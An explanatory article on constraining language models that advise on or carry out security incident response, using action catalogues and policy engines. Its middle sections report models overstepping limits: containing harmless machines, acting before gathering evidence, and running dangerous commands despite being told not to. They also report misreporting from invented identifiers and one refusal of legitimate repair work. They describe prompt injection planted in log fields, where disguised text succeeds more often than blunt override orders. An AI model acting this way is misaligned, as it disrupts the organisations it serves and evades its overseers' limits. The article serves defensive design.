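# Limiting what a language model can recommend and do in security incident response

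## Incident response, playbooks and the role given to a language model

Incident response is the work of finding an attack on an organisation's computer systems, stopping it from spreading, removing the attacker and restoring normal service. Many organisations give this work to a security operations centre (SOC), a team that watches their systems for attacks. SOCs have begun to use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to summarise alerts, investigate them and recommend what to do. Some products now let the model carry out the response as well, for example by cutting a computer off the network or disabling a user's account.

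Such actions can stop an attack within seconds, but if the model picks the wrong computer, they can also keep a hospital ward or a payroll department from working. Engineers therefore limit the model with measures such as a fixed list of permitted actions, checks on the details of each action, and rules about who may order what. Many of these limits come from how SOCs worked before language models.

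### From alert to recovery

A SOC works from telemetry, which means the logs, alerts and measurements that an organisation's systems produce. Most of it records ordinary activity. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the US government's standard guide to incident response, distinguishes events from incidents. An event is anything observable that happens on a computer system, such as a login or a software update. An incident endangers the organisation's information or systems, or breaks its security rules. Analysts spend much of their time working out which events are incidents.

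*Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) divides the work of a security operations center (SOC) into detection, analysis and response. During detection, software raises an alert about suspicious activity. During analysis, a person judges whether the alert is real and how serious it is. The most junior analysts sort the alerts and pass the difficult ones to more experienced colleagues, who investigate them in depth. The most senior analysts handle major incidents and look for attackers that no alert has revealed.

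The first stage of response, containment, stops the attack from spreading by isolating a computer, blocking a network address or disabling an account. Eradication then removes what the attacker left behind and closes the way in. Recovery brings systems back, often from clean backups, and confirms that they work. Nelson and colleagues note that in 2012, when the previous edition of their guide appeared, organisations usually finished all three stages within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months.

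Containment is urgent, but acting faster is not always better. Nelson and colleagues describe teams that deliberately leave an attacker active in a closed-off environment to gather evidence, but warn that the delay can be dangerous because the attacker may break into other systems. Two competent analysts can disagree about whether to contain the same incident immediately.

The SOC uses three kinds of tool for most of the mechanical work. A security information and event management (SIEM) platform gathers logs from across the network, compares them with a baseline of normal activity and raises alerts. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software runs on each computer and records which programs start and what they connect to. The SOC can also use it to isolate a computer by blocking every connection except the one to the EDR control console. (Vendors call this software an "endpoint agent",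 which is unrelated to AI agents.) A security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) platform connects to the other tools and runs sequences of response steps through them.

These tools show a SOC only what someone has set them up to collect. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) gives the example of an organisation that collects logs from ten of its twelve Active Directory servers, the machines that manage user accounts on a Windows network. The SIEM has no record of anything an attacker does on the other two, so an analyst or language model relying on it will miss that activity.

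### How responses came to be automated

SOCs write playbooks for common types of incident, such as a stolen password or a ransomware infection. Each playbook is a reviewed sequence of steps for responding to one type. Nelson and colleagues describe playbooks that people follow, whereas a SOAR platform runs playbooks as software.

Antivirus programs quarantine malicious files without human approval. A SOAR playbook goes further because it uses several tools. If EDR software reports known ransomware on a laptop, for example, the playbook might look up the laptop's owner, check that the machine is not a server, isolate it, revoke the owner's credentials and open a ticket for an analyst. The Australian Signals Directorate lists quarantining systems, blocking traffic and revoking credentials among the actions that SOCs automate in this way.

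The people who write a playbook like this both choose the response and authorize it weeks or months before the incident. When the alert arrives, the platform only tests the conditions they wrote and runs the steps.

Automated playbooks work well for incidents that someone foresaw, but they go wrong when ordinary behaviour matches their conditions. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that a badly configured SOAR platform may mistake normal activity for an attack and isolate it, disrupting services. Containing systems or accounts that were never compromised is known as over-containment, and it was a problem for SOCs before any of them used a language model. The agency advises that organisations without an experienced security team should usually not buy a SOAR platform. Organisations that do buy one may need lawyers and software developers, as well as security staff, to work out what automation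 could break. Nelson and colleagues suggest automating some containment, but recommend that responders also be able to choose containment actions manually.

A second weakness of playbooks is that nobody can write a detailed procedure for every possible situation, as Nelson and colleagues acknowledge. Unusual cases therefore go to people, and SOCs are short-staffed. Kelly (2026), in *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*, reported a survey by Dropzone AI, which sells AI for investigating alerts. The survey found that 55% of security alerts are never investigated and that only 2% of organisations fully investigate every alert. The company has an interest in that finding, but complaints about too many alerts and too few analysts are also common in the research literature.

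A language model may help fill this gap because it can read an alert that no playbook anticipated, connect it with other telemetry and suggest a response. But the response is then chosen during the incident, and the people who used to approve responses in advance have not seen it.

### Adviser, selector or agent

How much this matters depends on the role the SOC gives the model.

When the model acts as an adviser, it writes free text. It might write that a login appears to have used a stolen password and suggest isolating the laptop. A person reads this, decides what to do, and does it in another tool.

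As a selector, the model receives an action catalogue, a closed list of the actions the SOC can carry out, and picks from it. It returns its choice in a fixed format with the details filled in, such as the name of the computer to isolate. Other software can read and test an answer in this format much more easily than a paragraph of advice.

As an agent, the model acts by issuing tool calls, which are structured requests to run a named function with given parameters. The surrounding software runs each call and returns the result, which the model uses to decide its next step.

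The boundaries are not sharp. An agent with only five functions available is also a selector, except that its selections take effect. An adviser can come close to being an agent if a tired analyst pastes its suggestions straight into a command line. The practical difference is how much stands between the model's output and a change to a working system. (Finer scales of autonomy exist, and they matter most for deciding when a person has to approve an action.)

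Surveys from 2026 suggest that AI is common in SOCs, but that AI with the power to act is much less common. *Staffing Is Top SOC Challenge Even as AI Proliferates, Says SANS* (Muncaster, 2026) reports on a survey of 444 practitioners by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. Of the respondents, 79% used AI or machine learning tools, but only 36% had built them into a defined workflow. SANS found that analysts were often adopting the tools individually, with little organisational structure for checking the results.

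*Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool* (Palmer, 2026) reports a survey by Flashpoint, a threat intelligence company, in which 25% of security teams were actively using agentic AI and 20% were running closed pilots. Another 35% were considering it for the next one to two years, and 20% had no plans to try it. The agents already in use mostly retrieved information and ranked alerts, though some blocked network addresses, which is a containment action. Many teams were wary of going further, and one respondent said that a confidently wrong agent is worse than a slow one.

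Dropzone AI's own numbers are higher. Kelly reported that 39% of the company's respondents had AI in full production and 39% used it for autonomous investigations. Part of the difference probably comes from the question asked, because an autonomous investigation can gather evidence and reach a verdict without changing anything on the network.

At least one product now takes action instead of only recommending it. In July 2026, Blackpoint Cyber, which runs security monitoring for other businesses, released an AI agent that contains attacks on Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace accounts. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026), the agent is on general release and acts alone only on threats it identifies with high confidence. Fairfield (2026), in *Blackpoint Cyber CEO Says New AI SOC Agent Marks Next Evolution*,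 reported containment in as little as 21 seconds, which is the vendor's best case. The company's chief executive, Gagan Singh, told her that the agent had spent a long time only making recommendations, while analysts compared each one with what they would have done. The interview gives no figure for how often the agent locks out a legitimate user.

Attackers are adding to the pressure for speed. In late November 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned that intruders were using AI agents to attack more organisations, faster. Its *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) recommended, among other steps, designating authorised users to "perform preapproved and tested containment actions during an incident". CISA meant human users, but its advice separates which actions are acceptable from who may take them, and a SOC that hands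 containment to a model has to decide both.

### An example, and three ways to get it wrong

In an invented example, a firm has 2,000 workstations and 3 domain controllers, the servers that check every login. One workstation, WS-114, is contacting a suspicious address on the internet. Its user's account has also logged in to DC-01, one of the domain controllers. A junior analyst sees both facts and asks a language model what to do.

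The login to DC-01 is troubling because normally only administrators log in to a domain controller. Other traffic between WS-114 and DC-01 would not be suspicious, since domain controllers check every user's password. The two facts alone are not enough to tell whether the user is an administrator with an infected workstation who was doing routine work on DC-01, or whether an attacker has taken over the account and reached one of the most sensitive machines in the firm.

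The model's answer could contain any of three errors.

- **An action or target that does not exist.** The model recommends isolating WS-1114, or calls a function that the firm's tools do not have.
- **A real action that is wrong.** The model recommends isolating DC-01, but the login was routine maintenance and the infection never left WS-114.
- **A correct action that nobody authorised.** The attacker really is on DC-01, and isolating it is the right decision, but the firm does not let junior analysts take domain controllers offline.

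A single safeguard will not deal with all three. Suppose the firm checks every answer against its catalogue of actions and its inventory of machines. The check would reject WS-1114 and the missing function. But DC-01 is in the inventory and isolation is in the catalogue, so the check would allow both the mistaken isolation and the unauthorised one.

A better model or better telemetry would make wrong choices rarer, but it would not change which actions an analyst is authorized to take. Nelson and colleagues expect an incident response policy to state which roles may disconnect or shut down equipment, and they note that senior leadership may keep the decision over high-impact actions such as shutting down critical services.

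A permission check can approve an action that is a mistake. The head of the SOC, for example, may be allowed to isolate any machine in the firm, so the check would not stop them from isolating the wrong one.

Wrong choices are the hardest of these errors for software to catch. A program can look up whether a machine exists and whether an analyst may isolate it, but not whether the person who logged in to DC-01 was an attacker. Invented details are not always caught either. A tool will usually reject a made-up computer name, but it may well accept a made-up network address, because any correctly formatted address looks valid. The firm could then block a supplier that has nothing to do with the attack.

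### Proposal and authorisation

The basic design for limiting a model lets it propose actions but not authorise them. The model submits each proposal in a structured form to a policy engine, which is software that applies written rules. The policy engine allows the action, denies it, or escalates it to a person. If the action is allowed, a separate program runs it. That program holds the passwords and keys for the EDR software and the other tools. The model has none of them, because with direct access to the tools it could bypass the policy engine.

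Writing a rule into the model's instructions, such as never to isolate a domain controller, is simpler than enforcing it with a separate program, but less reliable. The model would probably comply most of the time. However, it also reads computer names, email subjects and log entries, which may contain text an attacker wrote to influence it, a technique called prompt injection. A program that compares the proposed target with a list of domain controllers gives the same result whatever the log entries contain, as long as the attacker cannot change the list.

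Separating the two steps lets people decide in advance which actions are allowed, as they could with playbooks but cannot with a free-acting model. The model still chooses among those actions during the incident. The separation also allows a fast response. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) quotes Louis Eichenbaum of the security company ColorTokens, who drew a practical lesson from the FBI's advice, similar to CISA's warning: "decide in advance who has the authority to act". If a firm has made that decision and written it down as rules, software can apply them in well under a second. Otherwise, someone has to find the right manager during the incident, possibly at night.

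Authorisation can only check actions that the model proposes. If the model classifies the traffic from WS-114 as harmless and recommends nothing, the policy engine has nothing to check and the attack continues.

In the invented firm, the model might propose isolating WS-114, disabling the user's account, isolating DC-01, or some combination of these. Its output at this stage is only a short record that names an action and a target, so both machines are still online.

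## What models do with response tools when little restrains them

In the invented firm, the model has only proposed isolating a machine, but if it could run its own tool calls, that machine would already be offline. Researchers have measured how often models with this freedom invent a tool or a target, take containment action against something harmless, or follow instructions that an attacker planted in the evidence. Most of the tests are simulations, and many used models that newer ones have replaced.

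### Invented tools, names and addresses

Researchers call it tool hallucination when a model calls an unsuitable or nonexistent tool or invents parameter values. In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested four recent models (GPT-6.1 Sol, Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) on about 1,000 everyday requests, such as a question about the weather. Each request came with a list of tools that included one correct choice. GPT-6.1 Sol called an unsuitable or nonexistent tool least often, in 3.9% of cases, and DeepSeek most often, in 8.6%.

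The error rate rose sharply, to between 19.6% and 31.4%, when the researchers replaced the correct tool with one that did the same job under a different name. This is apparently because training predisposes models to certain tool names. In a separate check, Qi and colleagues gave six other models no tool list and asked each question ten times. On average, a model's most frequent tool name made up 61 to 78% of its answers.

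A SOC could easily run into this problem because security products use different names for the same action. A long list of similar names is also risky. When the researchers added tools that sounded like the correct one but did something else, the four recent models chose the wrong tool in 13.6 to 20.3% of cases.

These figures combine errors with very different consequences, such as calls to nonexistent tools, which fail, and calls to the wrong real tool, which run. The researchers also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which may have caused more mistakes.

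Models invent targets as well as tools. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,398 runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model repair software. Of 120,801 tool calls, 9,595 (about 8%) relied on something that didn't exist, such as a missing file or an undefined function, or broke the tool's format. Almost 44% of the runs contained at least one such call. The agents usually received an error message, and those that recovered needed a median of three extra steps. In 30.3% of the traced cases, the agent never retried the failed command with a correct target.

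A made-up value is more dangerous when it produces no error. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes a factory system that used Qwen3-32B to answer questions about production data. When a user asked about defects at one workstation, the model made up an identifier for it. The database found no matching records, and the model reported that quality there was excellent, although the station had the most defect reports on the line that week. In a controlled test of 72 tool calls, the model made up 43% of the identifiers. A model at the invented firm could make the same mistake by searching the logs for WS-1114 instead of WS-114, finding nothing and concluding that the workstation was clean.

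Older tests also suggest that agents recover better from choosing a wrong tool than from giving a tool a wrong value. In *More Vulnerable than You Think* (2025), which included Llama 3.1 models, choosing a wrong tool cut task success by less than 8%, because most agents detected the error and tried another tool. Invented parameters usually cut it by more than 12%, because the agents accepted whatever result came back. Incomplete requests are a likely source of these invented values. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, reports that models tend to make up required details that a request leaves out instead of asking for them.

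Models also invent details in security work. *Beyond the Syntax* (2026) tested language models on writing rules for network intrusion detection systems, which raise an alert when traffic matches a pattern. It measured the share of rules that contained an internet address or a known vulnerability unrelated to the material supplied. Almost no model exceeded 10%, and several made no such errors, but the share rose quickly when the models were also given example attack code. Most of the invented details were internet addresses.

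Other results are more encouraging. In *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test of incident investigation, an agent built on a leading model used every forensic tool that the designers expected for each type of attack. A model also has little room to invent actions when the list of available ones is short. In *PocketAgents*, Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior (2026) ran 18 simulated attacks in which the model could request only one action, a network block, and it never requested anything else. In 13 trials a valid block contained the attack, in one the model decided not to act, and in four the software rejected a badly formatted report. But every trial included an attack, so the experiment could not show how often the model would block harmless traffic.

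### Permitted tools, wrong targets

Barnes (2026), in *OpenSec*, measured how often models contain the wrong target. The model plays the defender in a simulated incident. It can search logs, open emails and read alerts. It also has three containment tools, which isolate a computer, block an internet domain or reset a user's account, and a tool for submitting a report.

A second language model plays the attacker. It follows a fixed route from a phishing email to a stolen password, a second computer, the firm's data and an attempt to send that data out. It can choose between some variations but cannot leave the route. The defender has 15 steps, and the attacker keeps advancing unless the defender contains the attack. A defender that investigates for too long may therefore lose the data.

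Barnes scored the actions each model carried out and ignored what the model wrote about containment in its report. Four models each played 40 incidents, which the paper calls episodes.

| Model | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with at least one wrong containment | Containment actions preceded by trusted evidence about the target | Average step of first containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
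| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 37.5% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 54.2% | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 42.9% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 39.2% | 10.6 |

All four models identified the real threat when they acted, but they also acted against computers, domains and accounts unrelated to it. GPT-5.2 took at least one containment action in every episode, usually after only a few steps of investigation.

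The rates of wrong containment are per episode, so GPT-5.2's 82.5% is a share of its episodes, not of its actions. Barnes also reports a "blast radius", the ratio of wrong to correct containment actions in an episode. It was between 0.42 and 0.44 for every model, or about three wrong actions for every seven correct ones. Security engineers normally use blast radius to mean the systems, accounts and services that an action would disrupt if it were wrong. Barnes's ratio does not measure that disruption, because it counts isolating a spare laptop the same as isolating a domain controller.

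The evidence column shows what Barnes calls the evidence-gated action rate, the share of containment actions for which the model had first fetched trusted evidence about the action's target. GPT-5.2 skipped this check for more than 60% of its actions. Some of those actions were still correct, but a model that guesses correctly may not do so in the next incident. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took more than twice as many steps as GPT-5.2 before acting, but it had looked up its targets only slightly more often.

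In a later round of OpenSec, which tested eight models, the share of episodes with a wrong containment ranged more widely, from 45% to 97.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest share. Claude Sonnet 4.6 looked up its targets most often, before 72.2% of its containment actions, but still contained something harmless in 92.5% of episodes. Both can be true because the evidence rate measures only whether a model looked up its target, not whether what it found justified the action.

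The most important lesson for limiting a model is that a closed list of tools does not stop it from choosing the wrong target. All of these models already had such a list, with only three containment actions, and a SOC would want all three in its catalogue. Because the models' mistakes were in the choice of target, a check against the list of permitted actions would have missed them, just as it would have missed the mistaken isolation of DC-01.

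OpenSec is better evidence that this problem exists than of how large it is. With 40 episodes, a model measured at 45% could have a true rate anywhere between roughly 31% and 60%. Barnes also didn't test human analysts on the same incidents, and experienced people might also isolate some harmless machines under a 15-step limit with an attacker advancing. The instructions also listed every containment tool with example calls, which may have encouraged the models to use them.

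The overall score has a different weakness, because it deducts nothing when a model fails to contain the attack. A model gains a point for each correct containment and loses half a point for each wrong one, up to a cap. The four models did not train on this score, so it affects their ranking but not their behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the fewest episodes with a wrong containment, partly because it contained nothing in 15 of its 40 episodes. It also had the lowest overall score. DeepSeek 3.2 had the highest, despite acting against something harmless in 65% of episodes. A SOC choosing a model would need to know both how often the model disrupts harmless systems and how often it lets an attacker continue.

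Models can also do too little. In *SecRespond*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models copies of the disks of ten compromised cloud servers and asked each model to explain the attacks and plan the repairs. Every model was better at finding problems than at planning how to fix them. GPT-5.5, for example, scored 70.7% for detection but 36.0% for planning. Wang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to incomplete plans rather than wrong actions. A model might recommend stopping a malicious program but not changing the passwords the attacker had stolen. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best overall results, but it refused on safety grounds to work on one of the ten servers.

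These findings are compatible with OpenSec, because the same model could isolate a healthy server early in an incident and later declare the job finished with a backdoor still in place. Wang and colleagues asked for a written plan and gave credit for each necessary repair, whereas Barnes let models act and counted the harmless targets they acted against.

### Instructions planted in logs

Prompt injection is a particular problem in security work because attackers write part of the evidence a SOC has to read. A failed login may leave the attempted username in a log, and a web server usually records the page a visitor requested. An attacker can type a sentence into either field without breaking into anything. An analyst would see an odd username, but a language model receives the log and its instructions as text in the same input and may treat the sentence as an instruction.

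OpenSec planted such text in its emails and logs. Barnes counted an attack as successful if the model used a name or address that appeared only in the planted text. Crude orders to ignore previous instructions succeeded in at most 7% of episodes, while text that fitted naturally into the incident succeeded in 15 to 25%.

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested the problem with far fewer limits on the model. Its agents investigate faults in cloud systems rather than doing SOC work, but the logs are similar. They could issue any command, but the test software recorded the commands instead of executing them. Shah planted commands in 32 logs and error reports, added 10 harmless ones for comparison, and ran each five times on eight models. The instructions in the main test allowed the model to investigate and fix problems. A second version told it to report its findings and not carry out any fixes.

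| Model | Ran the planted command word for word | Did so despite the instruction not to carry out fixes | Ran a dangerous command on harmless logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 0% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% | 18% |
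| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Both the choice of model and the wording of the attack matter a great deal. Models that recognised planted text when it openly claimed to override their instructions often obeyed planted text that looked like an ordinary repair note. GPT-4o, for example, resisted one blatant attack in all five trials but followed one disguised attack in all five.

The results on harmless logs show that an agent can cause damage without an attacker. Some of these logs described repairs that engineers had already completed, and a model that treats such a record as an instruction may repeat the repairs. Llama 3.3 70B ran a dangerous command in 44% of these trials. Shah identified dangerous commands by matching patterns in their text but did not check how accurate the patterns were.

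Recognising an attack did not always stop a model from acting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged the planted text in about 72% of the attack trials and never ran the planted command. But in 19.4% of those trials it ran a dangerous command of its own, which it never did on the harmless logs. Claude Opus 4.6 ran dangerous commands about as often under attack (15.6%) as on harmless logs (18%), so many of its actions probably came from a general tendency to make changes. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro removed the most suspicious part of a planted command and ran the rest, which changed a setting on a production system.

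Telling the models not to carry out fixes worked well for seven of the eight, and it stopped every dangerous command on the harmless logs. But Llama 3.3 70B ran the planted command in 30% of trials despite the instruction. Such an instruction also asks the model only to advise the SOC, not to act for it. Removing the tools that make changes would enforce that limit without relying on the model to comply.

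Commercial filters missed almost all of the 32 attacks. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield detected one, and Google's Model Armor detected none. Amazon's filter does not inspect the results of tool calls, so it could not have caught any of the attacks on their way in. An open-source classifier also detected one attack, but raised a false alarm on a harmless log. Shah found that the filters did detect the same planted text when it was tested outside the log. The surrounding timestamps and error messages seem to have made it look routine.

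A closed list of response actions would have prevented most of what the LogJack agents did, because a SOC has no reason to offer a tool that runs arbitrary commands. But an attacker may only need to persuade the model to overlook the attack.

In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested this with GPT-4o-mini, which had no tools. They asked it to classify log entries, summarise them or recommend a response. For each task, they tried four styles of planted text against four levels of defence, using 120 malicious log entries in each of the 48 combinations.

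Blunt orders to call an entry harmless never changed how the model classified it, but false claims of authority led the model to label 68% of the malicious entries as harmless when no defences were in place. Summaries were the most vulnerable. Without defences, text that imitated the structure of the log misled the model in 96% of them. The misleading summaries left out the attack, played it down or concluded that nothing needed to be done. They almost never called it harmless outright, so software that looked only for an explicit "harmless" verdict would have missed nearly all of them. Recommendations were harder to corrupt, but in the worst case the model advised against acting on 39% of the malicious entries.

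The defences made attacks less successful, but none stopped them all. Pandey and Bhujang labelled log fields as untrusted data, filtered out suspicious phrases and, in the strictest version, allowed the model only a few fixed answers. The attacks' average success rate across all tasks and attack styles fell from 26.6% to 11.8%. Even with fixed answers, the most effective attacks misled 38% of summaries and 20% of recommendations. In these cases the model picked the wrong permitted answer, much as the OpenSec models picked the wrong target for a permitted tool.

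A misleading summary can also make a human check fail. If the summary of the WS-114 alert leaves out the login to the domain controller, DC-01, the junior analyst has little reason to investigate that machine or to question a proposal that ignores it.

The study used one small, older model and artificial logs, so its exact rates may not apply elsewhere. The more recent *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) found a similar gap. Attacks that only had to change the agent's written output succeeded in 35.7% of cases, compared with 2.5% for attacks that required it to use a sensitive tool.

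### Whether newer models behave better

The newest models in OpenSec and LogJack date from early 2026, and tests of later models suggest that resistance to planted text has improved. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that in a general injection test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases, compared with 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. Anthropic, which makes both models, describes Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on an external injection test.

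These tests did not use security logs, and a model's resistance varies with its environment. VentureBeat reported that 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment all failed. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. Repeated attempts matter in a SOC because an attacker can easily write thousands of log entries.

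An attack can also do damage without taking full control. In *INFUSE* (2026), which covered mostly older or smaller models, planted instructions succeeded in 19.6% of attacked runs on average. Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the less susceptible, at 8.4%, but attacks reduced the share of user tasks it completed from 75.0% to 52.6%. In a SOC, an agent under attack could leave an investigation unfinished. GPT-5 completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, but it often carried out the attacker's instructions as well, which a user who checked only that the task was done would not have noticed.

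Comparing rates between studies is risky because small scoring choices can change the rates greatly. In an example from *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026), the same recorded runs produced an attack success rate of either 21.7% or 1.2%. The higher figure counted every use of the tool the attacker wanted, while the lower one counted only uses with the attacker's parameters. LogJack's main figures avoid this particular error because Shah counted only exact copies of the planted command.

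Newer models may also have been trained on the tests. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), researchers gave models the questions from an old public SOC exercise but no access to its logs. GPT-5.6 Sol still earned 50.5% of the points and Claude Fable 5 earned 14.6%, so some models had probably been trained on the answers. OpenSec is public too, so a high score from a future model would be more convincing if it came from unpublished incidents.

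Restraint still seems to be a problem. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on tasks in areas such as customer service, finance and healthcare. None of the tasks involved containing an attack, but the design resembles Barnes's evidence-gated action rate. In 131 of the cases, the agent had to establish certain facts before taking a single action, such as confirming that a charge was a duplicate before refunding it.

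When the agents acted in these cases, they did so before gathering all the required evidence 37.0 to 66.9% of the time. The figure was about 39 to 43% for Claude Opus 5, depending on the software that connected it to its tools, and about 46 to 50% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An early action could still be correct, since the charge might really have been a duplicate. Once the agents had the evidence, they nearly always acted correctly.

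The models did far better when they only had to judge an action that someone else had chosen. On a separate set of cases, Claude Opus 5 correctly decided whether to allow, block or postpone the action at least 96% of the time. Lin and colleagues also tested three of the systems on both tasks using the same cases. All three judged at least 95% of the proposed actions correctly, but none succeeded in more than 52% of cases when it had to investigate and act for itself.

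Lin and colleagues also hid a decisive record from agents built on three of the models, so the agents could not find out what they needed to know. The agents still acted in about half of those cases. Warning them that missing evidence does not mean an action is safe made no clear difference.

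## The list of approved actions

Shah's LogJack agents could issue any command they could write. An action catalogue restricts a model to listed actions, as long as the SOC stores the catalogue where the model cannot change it. When an incident begins, the surrounding software copies each action's name and description into the model's input. A separate program then looks up the model's choice in the original catalogue and rejects any that isn't there.

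The model never writes the command sent to the EDR software or the firewall. An engineer wrote and tested that command when adding the action to the catalogue, and the program only inserts the parameters.

*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) describes a system in which a successful prompt injection can still lead only to actions that the policy engine permits. The paper traces this idea, which predates language models, to two standards for industrial control systems. Both restrict automated containment to actions that the operators have vetted.

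### One entry in full

Software needs an entry to run the action, and people need the entry to judge whether the action still belongs on the list. The fictional firm's entry for isolating a computer might look like this.

| Field | Entry for `isolate_host` |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Block every network connection of one computer except the one to the EDR console, to stop an attack from spreading |
| Parameters | `host_id`: an identifier from the inventory; `incident_id`: the number of an open incident; `evidence_id`: the number of a stored alert |
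| Required evidence | At least one EDR or network alert about this computer |
| Reversibility | Reversible, but the user loses working time and open connections |
| Undo step | `release_host` with the same `host_id`, or an analyst in the EDR console |
| Owner | Head of endpoint security |
| Version | 3, approved 2 November 2026, valid until 2 February 2027 |
| Approval rule | Workstation: any analyst on duty. Domain controller: head of the SOC |

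*Automated Response Playbook Criteria*, a practitioner's guide for AI agents and SOAR playbooks, has a stricter evidence rule. It requires a high-confidence EDR alert, such as confirmed ransomware, and a file with more than ten malicious verdicts in Google's threat intelligence service. A further condition, about the addresses the computer contacted, begins with "AND/OR", so a programmer has to find out whether it is compulsory, although an analyst can work with the ambiguity. The guide also lists machines that automation must never isolate, such as domain controllers.

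After a computer is isolated, the guide has the software query the EDR system to confirm the isolation and then test that another machine can't connect to the computer. If either check fails, an analyst takes over. Without these checks, a SOC could believe it had contained an attack that was still spreading.

Most containment actions have an obvious undo step. *Response action descriptions*, from the security company Arctic Wolf, pairs containing a computer with removing it from containment, and disabling a user with enabling one. Terminating a process has no matching undo step, and restarting a program does not restore what it held in memory.

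Even a reversible action can do lasting harm, and practitioners disagree about how much that matters. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a study of SOC staff, one participant considered automated actions too risky. Another thought delay was more dangerous, because an administrator can unlock an accidentally locked account the next day. An overnight lockout is easier to accept for an office worker than for a nurse on a night shift.

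### How much one action should do

A catalogue can hold single actions or whole playbooks. One entry could be a playbook that isolates a laptop, revokes its owner's credentials and opens a ticket. Reviewers then approve the order of the steps in advance, and the model cannot skip any of them, even when only some are appropriate. If the user of WS-114 is the only administrator on shift, for example, the firm may want to isolate the laptop without revoking that person's credentials.

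*AgentSOC* (2026) describes a more flexible system that draws on a set of single actions, including revoking a session, restricting privileges and monitoring only, and combines them into a new playbook for each incident. Software sends playbooks with a high projected impact to an analyst and lets the others proceed. This approach fits more incidents, but nobody has reviewed the combination beforehand, so the whole plan needs a check such as the one in *SOCpilot* (2026). A SOC can also mix the two approaches, using single actions for most containment and playbooks when the order matters, for example to copy an infected disk before wiping it.

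Narrow actions limit the damage from a wrong choice. A `block_address` action that accepts ranges could cut off an entire supplier, while a narrower version would accept one address and lift the block after 24 hours. But narrow actions can also make the list longer. If a firm splits isolation into separate actions for laptops, desktops and servers, the model has to choose among similar names, which Qi and colleagues found to be a common source of errors. It is usually simpler to keep one action and let the approval rule depend on the target, as the `isolate_host` entry does.

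The list should include two actions that change nothing on the network, `no_action` and `ask_person`. Without them, a model that must choose from the list has to contain something even when the alert is harmless. The model should have to give a reason for choosing either one. The SOC can then review a sample of the `no_action` decisions and find attacks that the model dismissed, though only after the fact. An attacker may plant text to make the model choose `no_action`, so it is not a safe default. A model that chooses `ask_person` for every alert saves the analysts little work.

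### Requests that are not on the list

A model will sometimes request an action that is not in the catalogue. It might respond to the suspicious login to DC-01 by requesting `kill_session`, for example, when the firm has no such action. The program should reject the request, log it and return an error that lists the valid action names. After one or two failed attempts, it should pass the case to a person.

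If a model requests an action that isn't in the catalogue, the system should never run the nearest match. Suppose a model outputs `unisolate_host` to reconnect a computer, but the firm's catalogue lists that action as `release_host`. The most similar name in the catalogue is `isolate_host`, which does the opposite. Matching by meaning is also risky, because it could turn a request to end one session into an order to disable the account. If models keep using another name for an existing action, the catalogue's owner can check that both names mean the same thing and add the new one as an alias.

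The proposal to isolate WS-114 names `isolate_host`, so it passes, as would a proposal to isolate DC-01.

### How one general tool undoes the list

A closed list of action names doesn't limit what the model can do if one of those actions can run any command. Suppose an engineer adds `run_command`, which runs a line of text as a command on a named computer. The program accepts the action because it is in the catalogue, and the model can now delete user accounts, switch off the EDR software or shut down DC-01, even if the catalogue has no entry for any of these.

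Tools with less obvious names can give the model the same power, for example by running a script or sending a request to any web address. The test for each entry is whether it lets the model write code that a computer will run. The firm could replace `run_command` with `collect_evidence`, which runs one reviewed script and accepts only a computer's identifier. An analyst can type the rare command that no entry covers.

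### Two standards for writing actions down

The standards organisation OASIS publishes the CACAO format for playbooks and the OpenC2 format for single commands. A SOC can use them to write catalogue entries that work with more than one vendor's products.

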